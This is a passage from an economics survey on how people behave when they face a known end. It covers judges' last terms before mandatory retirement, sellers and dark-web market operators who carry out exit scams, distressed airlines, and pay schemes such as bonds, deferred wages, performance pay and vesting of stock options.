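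The original thirteen states appointed all their judges. Many states switched to elections in the mid-nineteenth century because reformers believed that judges could not restrain the politicians who appointed them. Shepherd quotes an Illinois delegate who assumed that judges would follow somebody, and who preferred "weather-cocks of public sentiment" to servants of the governor and legislature.

Kang and Shepherd, in *Free to Judge Revisited*, count 32 states with a mandatory retirement age, usually around 70. A judge who wins a term shortly before reaching that age cannot seek another. She is like a term-limited governor, except that her limit depends on her age rather than the number of terms she has served. Last-term judges are therefore older than most of their colleagues, so researchers have to show that age is not the reason these judges vote differently.

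### Ruling for the government

Shepherd studied nearly every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, more than 28,000 by over 470 judges. The study focuses on civil cases in which the state government, or some part of it, was a litigant. A governor who decides reappointments may remember a judge who often ruled against state agencies. Shepherd compared judges who needed reappointment with judges who faced only retention elections, which judges rarely lose.

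Judges who depended on the governor were 7 percentage points more likely to vote for the executive branch. With each year closer to the reappointment decision, they became about 1.6 points more likely to vote for a government litigant, and judges who depended on the legislature became about 1 point more likely. Gratitude for the original appointment would not explain this increase, since it should be strongest at the start of a term.

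Shepherd concludes that judges' favouritism towards the executive branch disappears in their last term before mandatory retirement, but the figures only partly support this. The table shows how much more likely these judges were to vote for the executive branch than judges who faced retention elections.

| Who decides on another term | All judges | Judges in their last term |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 7 points | 5 points |
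| Legislature | 8 points | 12 points |
| Voters, in partisan elections | 6 points | less than 1 point |

Only about a tenth of the votes came from judges in their last term, so the falls under governors and partisan elections could both be due to chance. There was no fall under legislatures, but only four states used this system. Shepherd suggests that judges in these states remained loyal to the politicians who had chosen them. The law there may instead favour the government more, in which case judges would rule for it in every term.

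Legislators may also have little need to pressure their allies. Between 1995 and 2014, judges appointed by the legislature's minority party voted more in line with the legislature if they could still win another term than if they could not. Judges appointed by the majority party showed no such difference. Averaging the two groups would therefore understate the effect on minority-party appointees.

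Shepherd's companion paper, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (2009), used the same four years of decisions. Conservative judges voted more liberally if Democrats would decide whether they got another term than if Republicans would. Judges in their last term did not respond to this kind of pressure.

Harvey and Yntiso explain that all these comparisons between states have a weakness, because the way judges keep their seats may affect which cases reach them. If defence lawyers know that the appeal judges will side with the prosecution, they may not appeal the close cases, where pressure on the judges would show.

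Harvey and Yntiso followed individual judges on New York's intermediate appeal courts, where the governor decides on reappointment. They examined about 83,000 votes by 80 judges in criminal appeals between 2003 and 2017. In the year before a reappointment decision, a judge was 1.8 percentage points less likely than usual to vote for the defendant, a fall of 13%. Where they could identify the defendant's race, they found the fall only when an all-white panel heard a Black defendant's appeal. In those cases, votes for the defendant fell by about half.

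The judges had reason to fear publicity. Harvey and Yntiso read a random sample of 60 news articles about these judges' criminal cases and found that 88% concerned votes in a defendant's favour. Many of the articles were hostile. The study does not cover last terms, but it is better evidence that judges respond to an approaching reappointment than the comparisons between states are.

### Overturning death sentences

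Judges who depend on voters have the most to fear from cases that voters care about. Shepherd recounts an interview in which a liberal member of Louisiana's supreme court admitted that he never dissented when the court upheld a death sentence. He disagreed with these decisions but expected voters to punish him for dissenting.

Hall (2014), in *Representation in State Supreme Courts*, examined whether judges across the country showed the same caution, and whether it disappeared in their last terms. In the 1990s, a large majority in every state supported the death penalty. Judges could not avoid the issue, because death sentences went to the state supreme court automatically. Hall used more than 8,000 votes in these cases from 1995 to 1998 to compare judges who could seek another term with judges about to reach the retirement age.

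Hall then estimated how likely a liberal judge in a conservative state with nonpartisan elections would be to vote against a death sentence. If elections to the court were competitive but the judge faced no other electoral threat, the estimate was 28% for judges who could run again and 34% for those in their last term. The 28% estimate was the same for judges under and over 60, which suggests that age did not cause the difference. If the judge's own seat was also unsafe and one party controlled the state government, the estimates were 17% for judges who could run again and 62% for those in their last term.

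The direction of the effect is plausible, but the size of the second gap is hard to accept. The fall from 28% to 17% among judges who could run again is what one would expect if they feared the voters. Judges who no longer care about elections should vote the same way however threatening the elections are, yet the estimate for last-term judges rises from 34% to 62%. Few judges are likely to have fitted such a specific description, so the 62% figure may be imprecise.

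### Campaign money

Judges who run for election need money, and much of it comes from people with an interest in their decisions. Judges who receive a larger share of their donations from business groups vote more often for businesses. Donors may be backing candidates who already agree with them, and judges may also favor their donors because they will need money for the next campaign. A last term helps separate these explanations, because the judge has the same opinions as before but no further campaign to pay for.

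In their 2023 book, *Free to Judge*, Kang and Shepherd compared last-term judges with other elected judges across the country over three years. The link between donations and votes was half to two-thirds weaker among the last-term judges.

Since these were different people, Kang and Shepherd later followed the same judges from one term to the next. They found 31 judges in eight states who had won contested elections and reached the retirement age between 2000 and 2023. They collected almost 6,900 votes that these judges cast in their last two terms, in cases between a business and either an individual or a government body.

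In the earlier term, judges whose share of donations from business was 10 percentage points higher were 5.4 points more likely to vote for the business. In the last term they were 4.6 points more likely to do so, which means the link between donations and votes was about 15% weaker. The link did not weaken further as retirement came closer, which is evidence against ageing as the explanation.

Kang and Shepherd present the new result as confirming the book, but the effect is much smaller, though more reliable because differences between judges cannot explain it. About 85% of the link between money and votes remained when the judge had no campaign ahead. Kang and Shepherd attribute that 85% to donors choosing candidates who agree with them. Some of it could also come from gratitude, or from a wish to be consistent, since a judge who has ruled one way for years would have to contradict her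 own opinions to change course.

The effect may be larger in the cases donors care about. Many of the business cases mattered only to the companies involved, and including them makes any influence harder to detect. Election disputes matter a great deal to political parties. According to the American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice*, judges favoured their own party more in these disputes when parties had given more money, and this influence largely disappeared among lame-duck judges.

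### Is a more independent judge a better one?

Where judges voted differently in their last term, they sided less with the people who could have given them another. Siding less with campaign donors is an improvement, because the right answer to a legal question does not depend on who paid for the judge's campaign. Favouring the government is also hard to defend, since one of a court's jobs is to restrain it. Having no further term to seek removed a bias from these judges' decisions, whereas Klein and Leffler's managers lost their only reason to be honest.

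Death sentences are harder to assess because the voting records do not show which ones deserved to be overturned. More reversals in a judge's last term could mean better judging or worse. Supporters of judicial elections want judges to answer to the public, but a judge in her last term can vote as she likes. Hall points out that some of these judges may be ignoring the law. Fear of the voters may be what stops a judge who dislikes the death penalty from overturning a sentence when the trial contained no serious error.

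Iowa's voters used this control in 2010, when they removed three state supreme court justices who had joined a unanimous 2009 ruling that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Kang and Shepherd recount in the book that the court's justices had won all 50 of their earlier retention votes. A leader of the campaign against the three said that voters had sent a message that it is "We the people," not "We the courts." In 2015, the US Supreme Court reached the same conclusion as the Iowa court. An Iowa justice in her last term could have joined the ruling without risking her seat.

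Voters may not want judges to follow public opinion closely. Kang and Shepherd cite surveys in which Americans say they want elected judges to follow the law strictly. They propose giving each judge a single long term, so that re-election never influences a decision. Every judge would then be in their last term, and voters could no longer replace one who turned out to be lazy or biased.

### Government jobs after retirement

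A judge in her last term still has a reason to please the parties to her cases if she wants something from them after she retires. Judges of India's Supreme Court retire at 65, and some then take prestigious government posts. Aney, Dam and Ko (2021), in *Jobs for justice(s)*, found that judges who wrote judgments in the government's favour were more likely to get such posts.

That link alone could mean that governments give jobs to judges who sincerely agree with them. Another version of the paper, *Jobs for Justices*, tests whether the prospect of a job changes judges' decisions, using government cases from 1999 to 2014. A government has time to reward a judge who retires well before the next election, but it may lose power before it can reward one who retires just before the vote. Retirement dates depend on judges' birthdays, and the court allocates cases at random, so judges control neither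 their chance of a reward nor the importance of their cases. Aney and colleagues found that the prospect of a reward made judges more likely to rule for the government.

The Indian judges were in the same position as Carey's legislators, who turned their attention to whoever controlled their next job. Because the retirement age was fixed, the judges did not have to win another term on the court, but they knew when they would need a new employer.

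### Retirement ages and the work of courts

A judge who no longer has to please anyone might also do less work, as state legislators do in their final terms. The studies of judges' votes do not measure effort, so the closest evidence comes from 14 states that introduced, between 1947 and 1994, a retirement age of 70, 72 or 75 for judges.

Ash and MacLeod compared these states' supreme courts in the eight years before and after the change, using courts elsewhere to allow for national trends. They measured performance by how often later judges cited a court's opinions with approval. That measure depends on how many opinions the court writes and how useful other judges find them. Citations rose by about 25% to 30%. The courts wrote more opinions, although they had no more cases to decide. Citations per opinion also seem to have risen, but that estimate is less certain.

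Ash and MacLeod calculate that replacing older judges with younger ones accounts for only about a third of the total effect on citations. The rules lowered the average age on these courts by three or four years. A judge's citations peak in her late forties and then fall, by about 1% a year on average and 1.6% a year around retirement age. Even at the higher rate, the change in ages would have raised citations by only about 8%.

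Part of the rest depends on which judges left. Courts could often invite retired judges back to hear some cases. Highly cited judges tended to stay longest, and this pattern was clearer under a retirement age. Ash and MacLeod suggest that chief justices invited back the best judges and let the others go.

Judges who were on the court both before and after the change also did better. Their citations rose by half to two-thirds as much as those of the court as a whole. Before the change, they may have spent time helping older colleagues. Judges of all ages also wrote about the same number of opinions, so the slowest judge limited the court's pace. When the oldest judges left, the others could write more.

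Ash and MacLeod compared courts before and after a retirement age took effect. They did not compare judges close to that age with the same judges earlier in their careers, so their results do not show how judges behave in their last term. They note that a judge who sees retirement coming might stop investing in her skills. If this happened, the other gains outweighed it, but a court-wide average does not show how large the loss was.

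A comparison of judges' last terms with their earlier ones would have to allow for ageing. If terms last eight years, a judge is on average eight years older in her last term than in the one before. If her citations fall by 1% to 1.6% with each year of age, they would be about 8% to 13% lower in her last term, even if she cared about her work as much as ever.

There are also reasons to expect judges to reduce their effort less than Holmstrom's managers do. State supreme court judges have few promotions left to win, and their pay does not depend on performance, so they have less career incentive to lose. A judge who hopes her court will invite her back after she retires has a reputation to protect until then. Harvey and Yntiso cite an earlier study by Ash and MacLeod, which found that judges who face contested elections produce fewer and worse decisions in election years. A judge in her last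 term has no campaign to run and could spend that time on her cases.

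## Marketplace histories of sellers and firms about to exit

Sellers usually choose their own exit date and need not tell customers, unlike governors or ageing judges, who must leave on a date set by law. Customers may therefore keep paying for a good reputation that the seller no longer protects.

How much a seller can gain this way depends on how long customers take to notice. The mechanic cheated only in his last period because his customers found out at once. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 pairs of boots a month at $50. A good pair costs $40 to make and a bad pair $25, so the firm earns $10,000 a month from good boots and $25,000 from bad ones. Customers take three months to notice that the boots have got worse, and then they stop buying. An owner who plans to close does best to switch to bad boots three months before the end, which adds $45,000 to her profit. If customers took six months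 to notice, she would switch six months before the end and gain $90,000.

### eBay sellers before they leave

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, looked for such behaviour in buyers' feedback on eBay. An earlier draft (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006) describes a sample of 819 sellers offering laptops, collectible coins or Beanie Babies between October 2002 and March 2003. They collected each seller's entire feedback history and used the number of comments to approximate sales. They counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to read them that way. Bad ratings were rare, and half the sellers had received no more than one negative.

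A seller's weekly sales had been growing by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 a week instead of 163. Later negative ratings hurt sales much less, but they arrived 25% faster than the first.

eBay sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Few sellers announce that they are leaving, so a feedback history shows only that the feedback stops. The seller may have retired, eBay may have closed the account, or the seller may have come back under another name, which Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) suggest sellers with bad records may do.

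### Did they cheat because they were leaving?

Complaints may rise before exit because sellers who have decided to leave start exploiting the trust they have built. The same rise could come from sellers who cheated with no plan to leave, got caught and gave up when sales collapsed, or from sellers who fell ill or ran out of money and sent parcels late for a month before closing.

Chance alone could produce a rise in complaints before sellers exit. Suppose every seller always does equally good work, 1% of buyers complain anyway, and sellers quit after a month with unusually many complaints. Complaints will then cluster just before exits, even though no seller's conduct has changed.

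In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, a seller with a perfect record works hard to keep it. The first negative rating makes the record worth less, so a seller who was only protecting it makes less effort, and more negative ratings follow. This resembles a last-period problem because the seller has less future income to lose, but the cause is damage to the reputation, and the seller need not be planning to exit.

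*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) uses a larger set of records, covering more than 1.5 million drug sales on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Buyers rate these sales much as they do on eBay. When 10% of a seller's sales in one month drew bad ratings, the seller's sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with poor ratings were also more likely to leave. That order of events favours the explanation that sellers leave because they were caught, although some may already have been planning to leave when they earned the bad ratings.

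The content of complaints could help distinguish sellers in trouble from sellers who are cashing in on their reputation. Bhaskar and colleagues classified 32,574 negative ratings and found that 60% concerned delivery, 29% alleged a scam and 7% concerned product quality. Sellers in trouble send parcels late, while those cashing in take the money and send nothing, but for the first few weeks the buyer knows only that no parcel has arrived.

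To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know when each seller decided to leave, perhaps from a cancelled lease or a last order to suppliers. They would also need test purchases, which measure quality directly, whether or not buyers complain. If quality fell after the decision but before any drop in sales, planned cheating would be the most likely cause.

A marketplace that announces its own closure would provide an even better test, because it gives every seller the same end date for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Agora, one of the largest drug markets, closed this way in 2015. If its sellers' ratings got worse in the final weeks while ratings on rival sites did not, the approaching closure would probably be the reason. The effect might be small, since sellers could take part of their reputation to the next site.

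### Markets that vanished with their customers' deposits

The operators of these markets are much clearer cases of planned exit. A buyer who pays a stranger for illegal goods cannot sue if nothing arrives, so many markets offer escrow, holding the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. This protects buyers from sellers but leaves the operator in control of all the payments in escrow. In an exit scam, the operator shuts the site without warning and keeps that money.

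Evolution was the largest of these markets in March 2015 and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) report in *Dealing with Uncertainty* that it stopped letting users withdraw money, blamed technical difficulties, and went offline within a week. Traders took two or three days to begin to realise what was happening. Eschenbaum and Liebert put the loss at about $34 million, Bhaskar and colleagues at more than $12 million, and Europol (2015) at over €11 million.

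Even the lowest of these figures, $12 million, is more than the operators could have earned honestly in a year. Evolution's sales had reached about $4 million a week, which at a 5% commission would bring in $200,000 a week, or about $10.4 million a year.

Bhaskar and colleagues list 83 drug markets that opened between 2011 and 2015 and later closed. They classify 37 of the closures as scams and 24 as voluntary, and attribute most of the rest to hackers or the police. The median scam came after 134 days of trading and the median voluntary closure after about 59. Voluntary closures may have come sooner partly because a market that attracts few customers has few deposits to steal.

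Some operators closed honestly when they could have stolen a great deal. After the FBI shut the first big market, Silk Road, in October 2013, its customers moved to two smaller ones, Sheep Marketplace and Black Market Reloaded. Sheep's listings nearly doubled in two weeks, and a month later it disappeared with its users' money. Black Market Reloaded could not handle the extra traffic, so it announced that it would close and gave users time to withdraw their funds. Bhaskar and colleagues call this "almost inexplicable". Intrinsic motivation would explain it, and fear of angry customers might too. Agora's operators also let everyone withdraw their money, but they said they planned to return, so they may still have had a reputation to protect.

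Rui-Siang Lin, who ran Incognito Market, wrongly thought he could disappear. *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) reports that he made more than $6 million from a 5% fee on sales. In March 2024 he closed the site, took at least $1 million of deposits and tried to extort money from his customers by threatening to publish their records. The court sentenced him for drug and money-laundering offences.

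Evolution's collapse also shows how little a new name can cost. Its sellers had to start again on Agora with no rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that the sellers' prices fell by up to 9% and recovered after about three months, at an average cost of $4,800 in lost revenue. A seller holding more than that in unfilled orders might gain by keeping the money and reopening under another name. A cheat would probably lose somewhat more, though, because Evolution's sellers kept their old encryption keys, so some customers could still recognise them.

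### Firms that may not survive

The managers of a firm close to bankruptcy have not chosen to exit and may still avoid it. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, draw on a 1991 model by Maksimovic and Titman to explain why quality might fall. If the firm defaults, its lenders bear the loss of future customers, so the owners have less reason to keep customers happy. Spending less on service also gives the firm more cash now, which might keep it alive until business improves. Phillips and Sertsios compare this to borrowing from customers without asking them.

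Phillips and Sertsios tested the idea on 21 US airlines between 1997 and 2008. Passengers know an airline's past record when they buy a ticket, but not how it will treat them on the day of the flight. They estimated each airline's risk of default from its debts and the volatility of its share price. They also looked at airlines in Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it reorganises its debts.

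| Airline's condition | Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | Average delay of late flights |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5.8 | 52 minutes |
| 60% risk of default | 7.7 | 65 minutes |
| In Chapter 11 | 5.3 | 43 minutes |

Airlines' service got worse as they approached default and recovered once they were bankrupt. Phillips and Sertsios attribute the recovery to a longer horizon, because managers in Chapter 11 hope to run the company afterwards and have to convince a judge that it can survive. But Chapter 11 also suspends most debt payments, which could also explain the recovery by leaving more money for baggage handlers.

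The decline in service before bankruptcy is a weaker result than the improvement in Chapter 11, which also appears in a simple comparison of the same airlines over time. Bad service can cause financial trouble, so Phillips and Sertsios used only the differences in default risk that they could trace to the kind of assets an airline owned. Airlines whose assets would fetch more in a liquidation can borrow more and are therefore more likely to get into difficulty. Without this restriction, the estimated decline is smaller and could be due to chance. Ribbink, Hofer and Dresner (2009), in *Airline Financial Distress and Customer Satisfaction*, found that over much of the same period, airlines in worse financial shape were instead more punctual and lost fewer bags.

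Workplace safety is another kind of quality that a firm can cut without anyone noticing at first. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from US workplaces to company accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

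Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash firms had, including a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits and the financial crisis. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers a firm's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. Most of these firms were in no danger of closing, so the most likely explanation is a shortage of money for training and repairs, not a short horizon. A firm about to close is usually also short of money, so a researcher who sees only its injury record could mistake one cause for the other.

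The airline results are harder to explain by a lack of cash alone, because distressed airlines also cut their fares. Phillips and Sertsios estimate that a 60% risk of default lowered prices by 28%. An airline that only lacked the money to handle bags properly would have no reason to cut fares, but one that cared mainly about the next few months might do so to take passengers from its rivals.

Giving lenders more control does not always make a firm plan further ahead. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace injuries rise when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain the power to demand cost cuts. A lender who wants to be repaid soon may care less about safety in five years than managers who expect to stay.

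### Choosing the date

A market operator who can leave at any time will compare what she could take today with what she could expect to take by waiting. Suppose a market has Evolution's weekly sales of $4 million, holds $12 million in deposits, charges 5% commission, and has a 5% chance each week of being closed by the police or hackers. If the market has stopped growing, waiting a week brings $200,000 in commission and a 95% chance of still having the $12 million, for an expected total of $11.6 million, so she does better to steal the deposits now. If deposits are growing by 5% a week, the expected total from waiting is $12.17 million, so she stays honest for another week.

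She therefore behaves well while trust is growing and leaves when it levels off near its peak. Evolution's history fits this. Its listings grew by more than 5% a week in late 2014, after the police closed a large rival, and by less than 3% a week in early 2015. However, the closure risk in the example is invented, and Evolution's operators may instead have left because they feared the police would close their market next.

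Other market leaders left in the same way. Nucleus became the leader after Evolution and Agora had gone, and ended in an exit scam in 2016. *Dark Web*, from the UN drug agency UNODC, describes how the market Abacus grew as its rivals disappeared. Abacus reportedly controlled over 70% of darknet sales in bitcoin before it ended in an exit scam in July 2025. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that when a market closes, its users tend to move to the one with the most trade. This movement gives the operators of the next leading market more money to steal.

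An end set by law or age is not linked to trust in this way, and others can prepare for it because the date is public. If Schelker is right, voters do this by electing an opposition legislature to restrain a lame duck. Evolution's users could have withdrawn their money, but they had no warning of when to do so.

Unlike the mechanic whose business might close in any period, a seller who chooses when to close knows the date, while customers have to guess. Customers can protect themselves by limiting how much the seller could take at once. Drug markets offered a form of escrow that did this by releasing money only when two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) agreed. Hardly anyone used it, perhaps because it was too much trouble. A month after Evolution vanished, the remaining markets had more listings than all the markets combined had before it vanished.

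A dishonest seller who chooses when to exit can wait for the best moment to cheat, which someone facing a term limit or a retirement age cannot do. The modest changes in the final terms of legislators and judges are therefore a poor guide to what such a seller would do. Not every seller who can choose the date has a reason to cheat at the end, however, and those who hope to sell the business under its old name have a reason to stay honest.

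## Pay, contracts and later careers as substitutes for a future

An owner who hopes to sell the business under its old name still has something to lose after the last customer has paid. Employers can give other departing experts something to lose by holding back part of their pay, paying more for good results in the final years, or offering another post afterwards. Unlike a random ending, these arrangements can work even when everyone knows when the expert will leave.

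### Money that misconduct can forfeit

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could stop the officials who enforce its laws from taking bribes. One answer is a bond, which the official pays when he starts the job and gets back when he retires, unless the government has caught him taking bribes. A pension that he can forfeit works the same way.

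Suppose a building inspector in his last week can take a bribe of $20,000, with a 25% chance that someone finds out. He will refuse if his expected loss is at least as large as the bribe, so the smallest bond that deters him is

gain from cheating / chance of detection = $20,000 / 0.25 = $80,000

If the inspector also loses the bribe when he is caught, a $60,000 bond is enough. But if the chance of being caught is only 1%, the bond has to be about $2 million, which few inspectors could raise.

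The bond needed to deter an inspector also grows with the number of chances he has to cheat. Once he has taken one bribe, he may lose his bond anyway, so a second bribe adds less to his risk. With a bond of $80,000, two bribes bring him $40,000 and an expected loss of only $35,000, so he takes both. If he could take ten in his last week, each with an independent 25% chance of discovery, the bond would have to be about $212,000.

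Auditors must also find the bribe before the government returns the inspector's bond. If they find it a year later, he has nothing left to forfeit. A pension keeps some money at risk for the rest of his life, although the amount shrinks with every payment.

Most employees could not post an $80,000 bond at the start of a career. *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?*, a 1979 paper by the economist Edward Lazear, describes a way to build up the bond through wages. The firm pays workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later, as Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) explains. A worker who is fired for misconduct loses the later overpayment.

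Suppose the inspector produces $50,000 a year and could earn the same elsewhere. His employer pays him $40,000 in each of his first 20 years and $60,000 in each of his last 20. Leaving interest aside, losing his job ten years before retirement would cost him $100,000, but losing it one year before would cost only $10,000. He will refuse the bribe only if losing his job would cost him at least $80,000, so this pay scale stops deterring him once he has fewer than eight years left. The employer most needs the deterrent in those last years, and rising wages can't provide it unless he also stands to lose a pension. In *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, Gibbons (1996) counts pensions that workers can forfeit as a form of deferred pay.

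Rising wages are also a weak incentive at the start of a career, because a new worker has not yet built up anything to lose. Akerlof and Katz (1988), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, show that rising wages are therefore an imperfect substitute for a bond that the worker posts on the first day. Without such a bond, the firm does best to pay more over the whole career than it needs to fill the job. This extra pay resembles the premium that customers pay to keep a firm honest in Klein and Leffler's model.

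A worker who earns more than he produces will want to stay on too long, which is why Lazear's firms need mandatory retirement. The scheme therefore depends on a fixed end date, which also creates a last period. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Balan argues that the US ban on mandatory retirement led firms to make fewer of these agreements with young workers, or to stop making them. But laws against age discrimination may also encourage these agreements, because they make it harder for a firm to dismiss older workers just as their overpayment begins.

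Deferred pay also lets the firm cheat, by accusing an honest worker of misconduct and keeping the money. Concern for its reputation for keeping promises discourages this only while the firm expects to go on hiring, so deferred pay cannot solve the worker's last-period problem if the firm is about to close.

### Paying more for results near the end

A bond deters misconduct but doesn't reward extra effort. Holmstrom's manager, who stopped trying in his final year, needs a reward for what he produces. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) extends Holmstrom's model by letting employers tie pay to output. The manager in this version dislikes risk, so he wants higher average pay if it depends partly on luck.

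Take a career of two years, with the same values as in the earlier example. Talent and luck each have a variance of 1, and effort a costs the manager a²/2. Future pay counts as much as present pay. Each year the employer pays a salary plus a share b of output. In the last year the best share is

b = 1/(1 + rV)

where r measures how much the manager dislikes risk, and V is the variance of his output given what employers already know about his talent. After one year of results, V is 1.5. If r is 2/3, the best share is 0.5, so the manager keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar he produces. His effort is then 0.5, whereas without performance pay it would be zero.

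In the first year the best share is only about 4 cents. Gibbons and Murphy give three reasons for the difference:

- Employers know less about the manager's talent, so his output is harder to predict and performance pay exposes him to more risk. This lowers the share from 50 cents to 43.
- A manager who turns out to lack talent will earn less in both years. Insuring him against this lowers the share to 29 cents.
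- An extra dollar of output in the first year raises his salary in the second by 25 cents. Career concerns therefore supply 25 of the 29 cents, and the contract has to supply only the other 4.

Under this contract the manager works harder in his last year than in his first, which reverses Holmstrom's result. Gibbons and Murphy found support for the theory in data on chief executives, whose pay depended more on their companies' stock-market performance when they were close to retirement. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, they also found that research spending was highest in the final years, which stronger share-based incentives might help explain.

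Boards could have another reason to choose such contracts. They can reward a younger executive for a good year by raising her pay slightly in each of many later years. An executive about to retire must receive the whole reward at once, so her current pay responds more to results even if reputation plays no part. The threat of dismissal also matters. *The Impact of the Likelihood of Turnover on Executive Compensation* presents a model in which performance pay, career concerns and dismissal can replace one another, so a manager who is unlikely to lose his job needs stronger performance pay at any age.

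In *CEO Compensation Structure following Succession*, Elsaid, Davidson and Benson (2009) studied 619 announcements of a new chief executive at US companies between 1991 and 2005. Share prices rose on average, but they rose less when performance pay made up more of the new executive's package. Elsaid and colleagues conclude that investors see little need for performance pay when an executive still has a career to protect. Investors may instead have worried about companies that had to offer unusual terms to attract anyone.

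Performance pay can reward only what the employer can measure. A garage owner who pays a departing mechanic a share of the bills gives him a reason to replace parts that work. Performance pay can also make cheating more profitable. An executive who receives 50 cents for each dollar of reported profit also receives 50 cents for each dollar he fabricates. Kalyta found signs of inflated profits only among retiring executives whose pensions rose with reported profits.

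### A seat on the board

The prospect of a later post can extend an executive's career concerns past retirement. Brickley and colleagues linked good performance to later board seats. Shareholder returns mattered most for a seat on the board of the executive's own company, while outside boards seemed to give more weight to accounting profits.

According to the University of Rochester's *Lure of Board Service Can Positively Impact Performance of Soon-to-Retire CEOs* (1997), 139 of the 277 executives in the study stayed on their own boards. In their final years, their companies' annual share returns had been 10.7% higher than those of companies whose executives left the board. An outside director earned about $44,000 a year on average. Allen Jacobson, the former head of the manufacturer 3M, was sitting on nine boards three years after he left, and the researchers estimated that they paid him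 about $598,000 that year.

*What's happened over the past 10 years* (Lee, 2007) repeated the analysis with 250 chief executives who left office between 1998 and 2002. Accounting profits no longer predicted seats on other companies' boards, and executives whose companies' shares had done well held fewer of these seats. Even in the original data, the link with profits came mostly from 27 executives who each held at least four outside seats. Share returns still predicted seats on the board of the executive's own company, more strongly than before.

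The share of retired executives with at least one board seat had also risen, from 75% to 94%. When almost everyone gets a seat, the prospect of one gives executives little reason to work harder. Seats on their own company's board remained harder to get, and only 45% of the later group had one.

Neither study shows that executives changed their behaviour to win a seat. Able executives probably run companies better and make more attractive directors, so the same link would appear even if none of them had thought about board seats until they retired. The behaviour that a later post encourages depends on who awards it. A board that wants a well-run company will reward good management, but the Indian government could reward judges for ruling in its favour.

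Offering executives a seat on their own board has a drawback for the company. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, point out that boards can use a succession to replace a chief executive who has lost touch with new opportunities and threats. Boston College's *Successor CEOs bring more change with predecessors out of the picture* reports that a predecessor who stays on as chair obstructs such changes and makes large shifts in performance, good or bad, less likely. The practice is common nonetheless. NACD Directorship (2025), a magazine for company directors, counted 93 S&P 500 companies that had disclosed a change of chief executive in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of the outgoing executives became executive chair, a post that usually lasts six to 18 months.

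### What executives did when companies removed the delay

Stock options give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so they gain value when the share price rises. She cannot use them until they vest, which typically takes three to five years, and she loses any unvested options if she leaves.

Suppose a chief executive holds 100,000 options and can cancel a useful project. The saving raises the share price by $2 until investors discover the damage two years later, when the price falls to $5 below what it would have been. Cancelling the project brings her $200,000 if she can cash in her options now, but costs her $500,000 if they vest in three years, because investors will have discovered the damage by then.

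An accounting rule led many US companies to remove the vesting delay on existing stock options. From 2005, companies had to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. They could avoid the charge on the old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. Early vesting cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options by 78%.

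These companies might have differed from others in ways that also affected investment, so Ladika and Sautner used the timing of the rule. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply in 2005, while the rest could wait until 2006. Most had chosen their financial year long before, and the two groups were otherwise very similar. When the options vested, investment fell by $14 million at the median company. Profits then rose and share prices went up for a while. Over the next year, chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

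In a 2014 version of the study, Ladika and Sautner found cuts in capital spending only at companies with little competition, and mainly at those that few financial analysts followed. Executives seem to have cut investment where outsiders were least likely to notice or punish it. The companies' shares did about 14% worse than the market over two years, after adjusting for risk, which suggests that the cuts eventually hurt shareholders.

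An early version of *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) reports that voluntary departures of chief executives rose from 6.9% to 11%. Sautner interprets this as more of them leaving before the damage became visible. Some may have wanted to leave for other reasons and stayed only to keep their options. In either case, removing the vesting delay also shortened how long executives expected to stay.

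This is better evidence about short horizons than most studies of retirement, because the companies' financial calendars were unrelated to the executives' plans. It applies only to companies that were willing to speed up vesting, and most of their chief executives were not in a known last period. The evidence may still help explain why Cazier found no research cuts before retirement, since unvested options can restrain executives close to retirement even when career concerns no longer do.

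The study also shows how easily an employer can give up its own protection. According to Sautner, hundreds of boards accepted a shorter horizon in return for accounting savings that averaged 23% of net income.

### Goodwill and a name to sell

An employer can also rely on gratitude. *Reciprocity in Dynamic Employment Relationships* (Fahn 2019) models a worker who responds to a generous wage by working harder, where a selfish worker would take the wage and do as little as possible. Early in the worker's career, the firm mostly motivates him by promising bonuses, and it keeps those promises because it would lose his future goodwill if it broke one. Near retirement there is less goodwill left to lose, so the firm cannot credibly promise large bonuses and relies more on generous wages. The higher wages only partly make up for the smaller bonuses, and effort still falls in the final periods. Fahn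 cites German survey data in which the link between a worker's sense of reciprocity and his effort is much stronger close to retirement.

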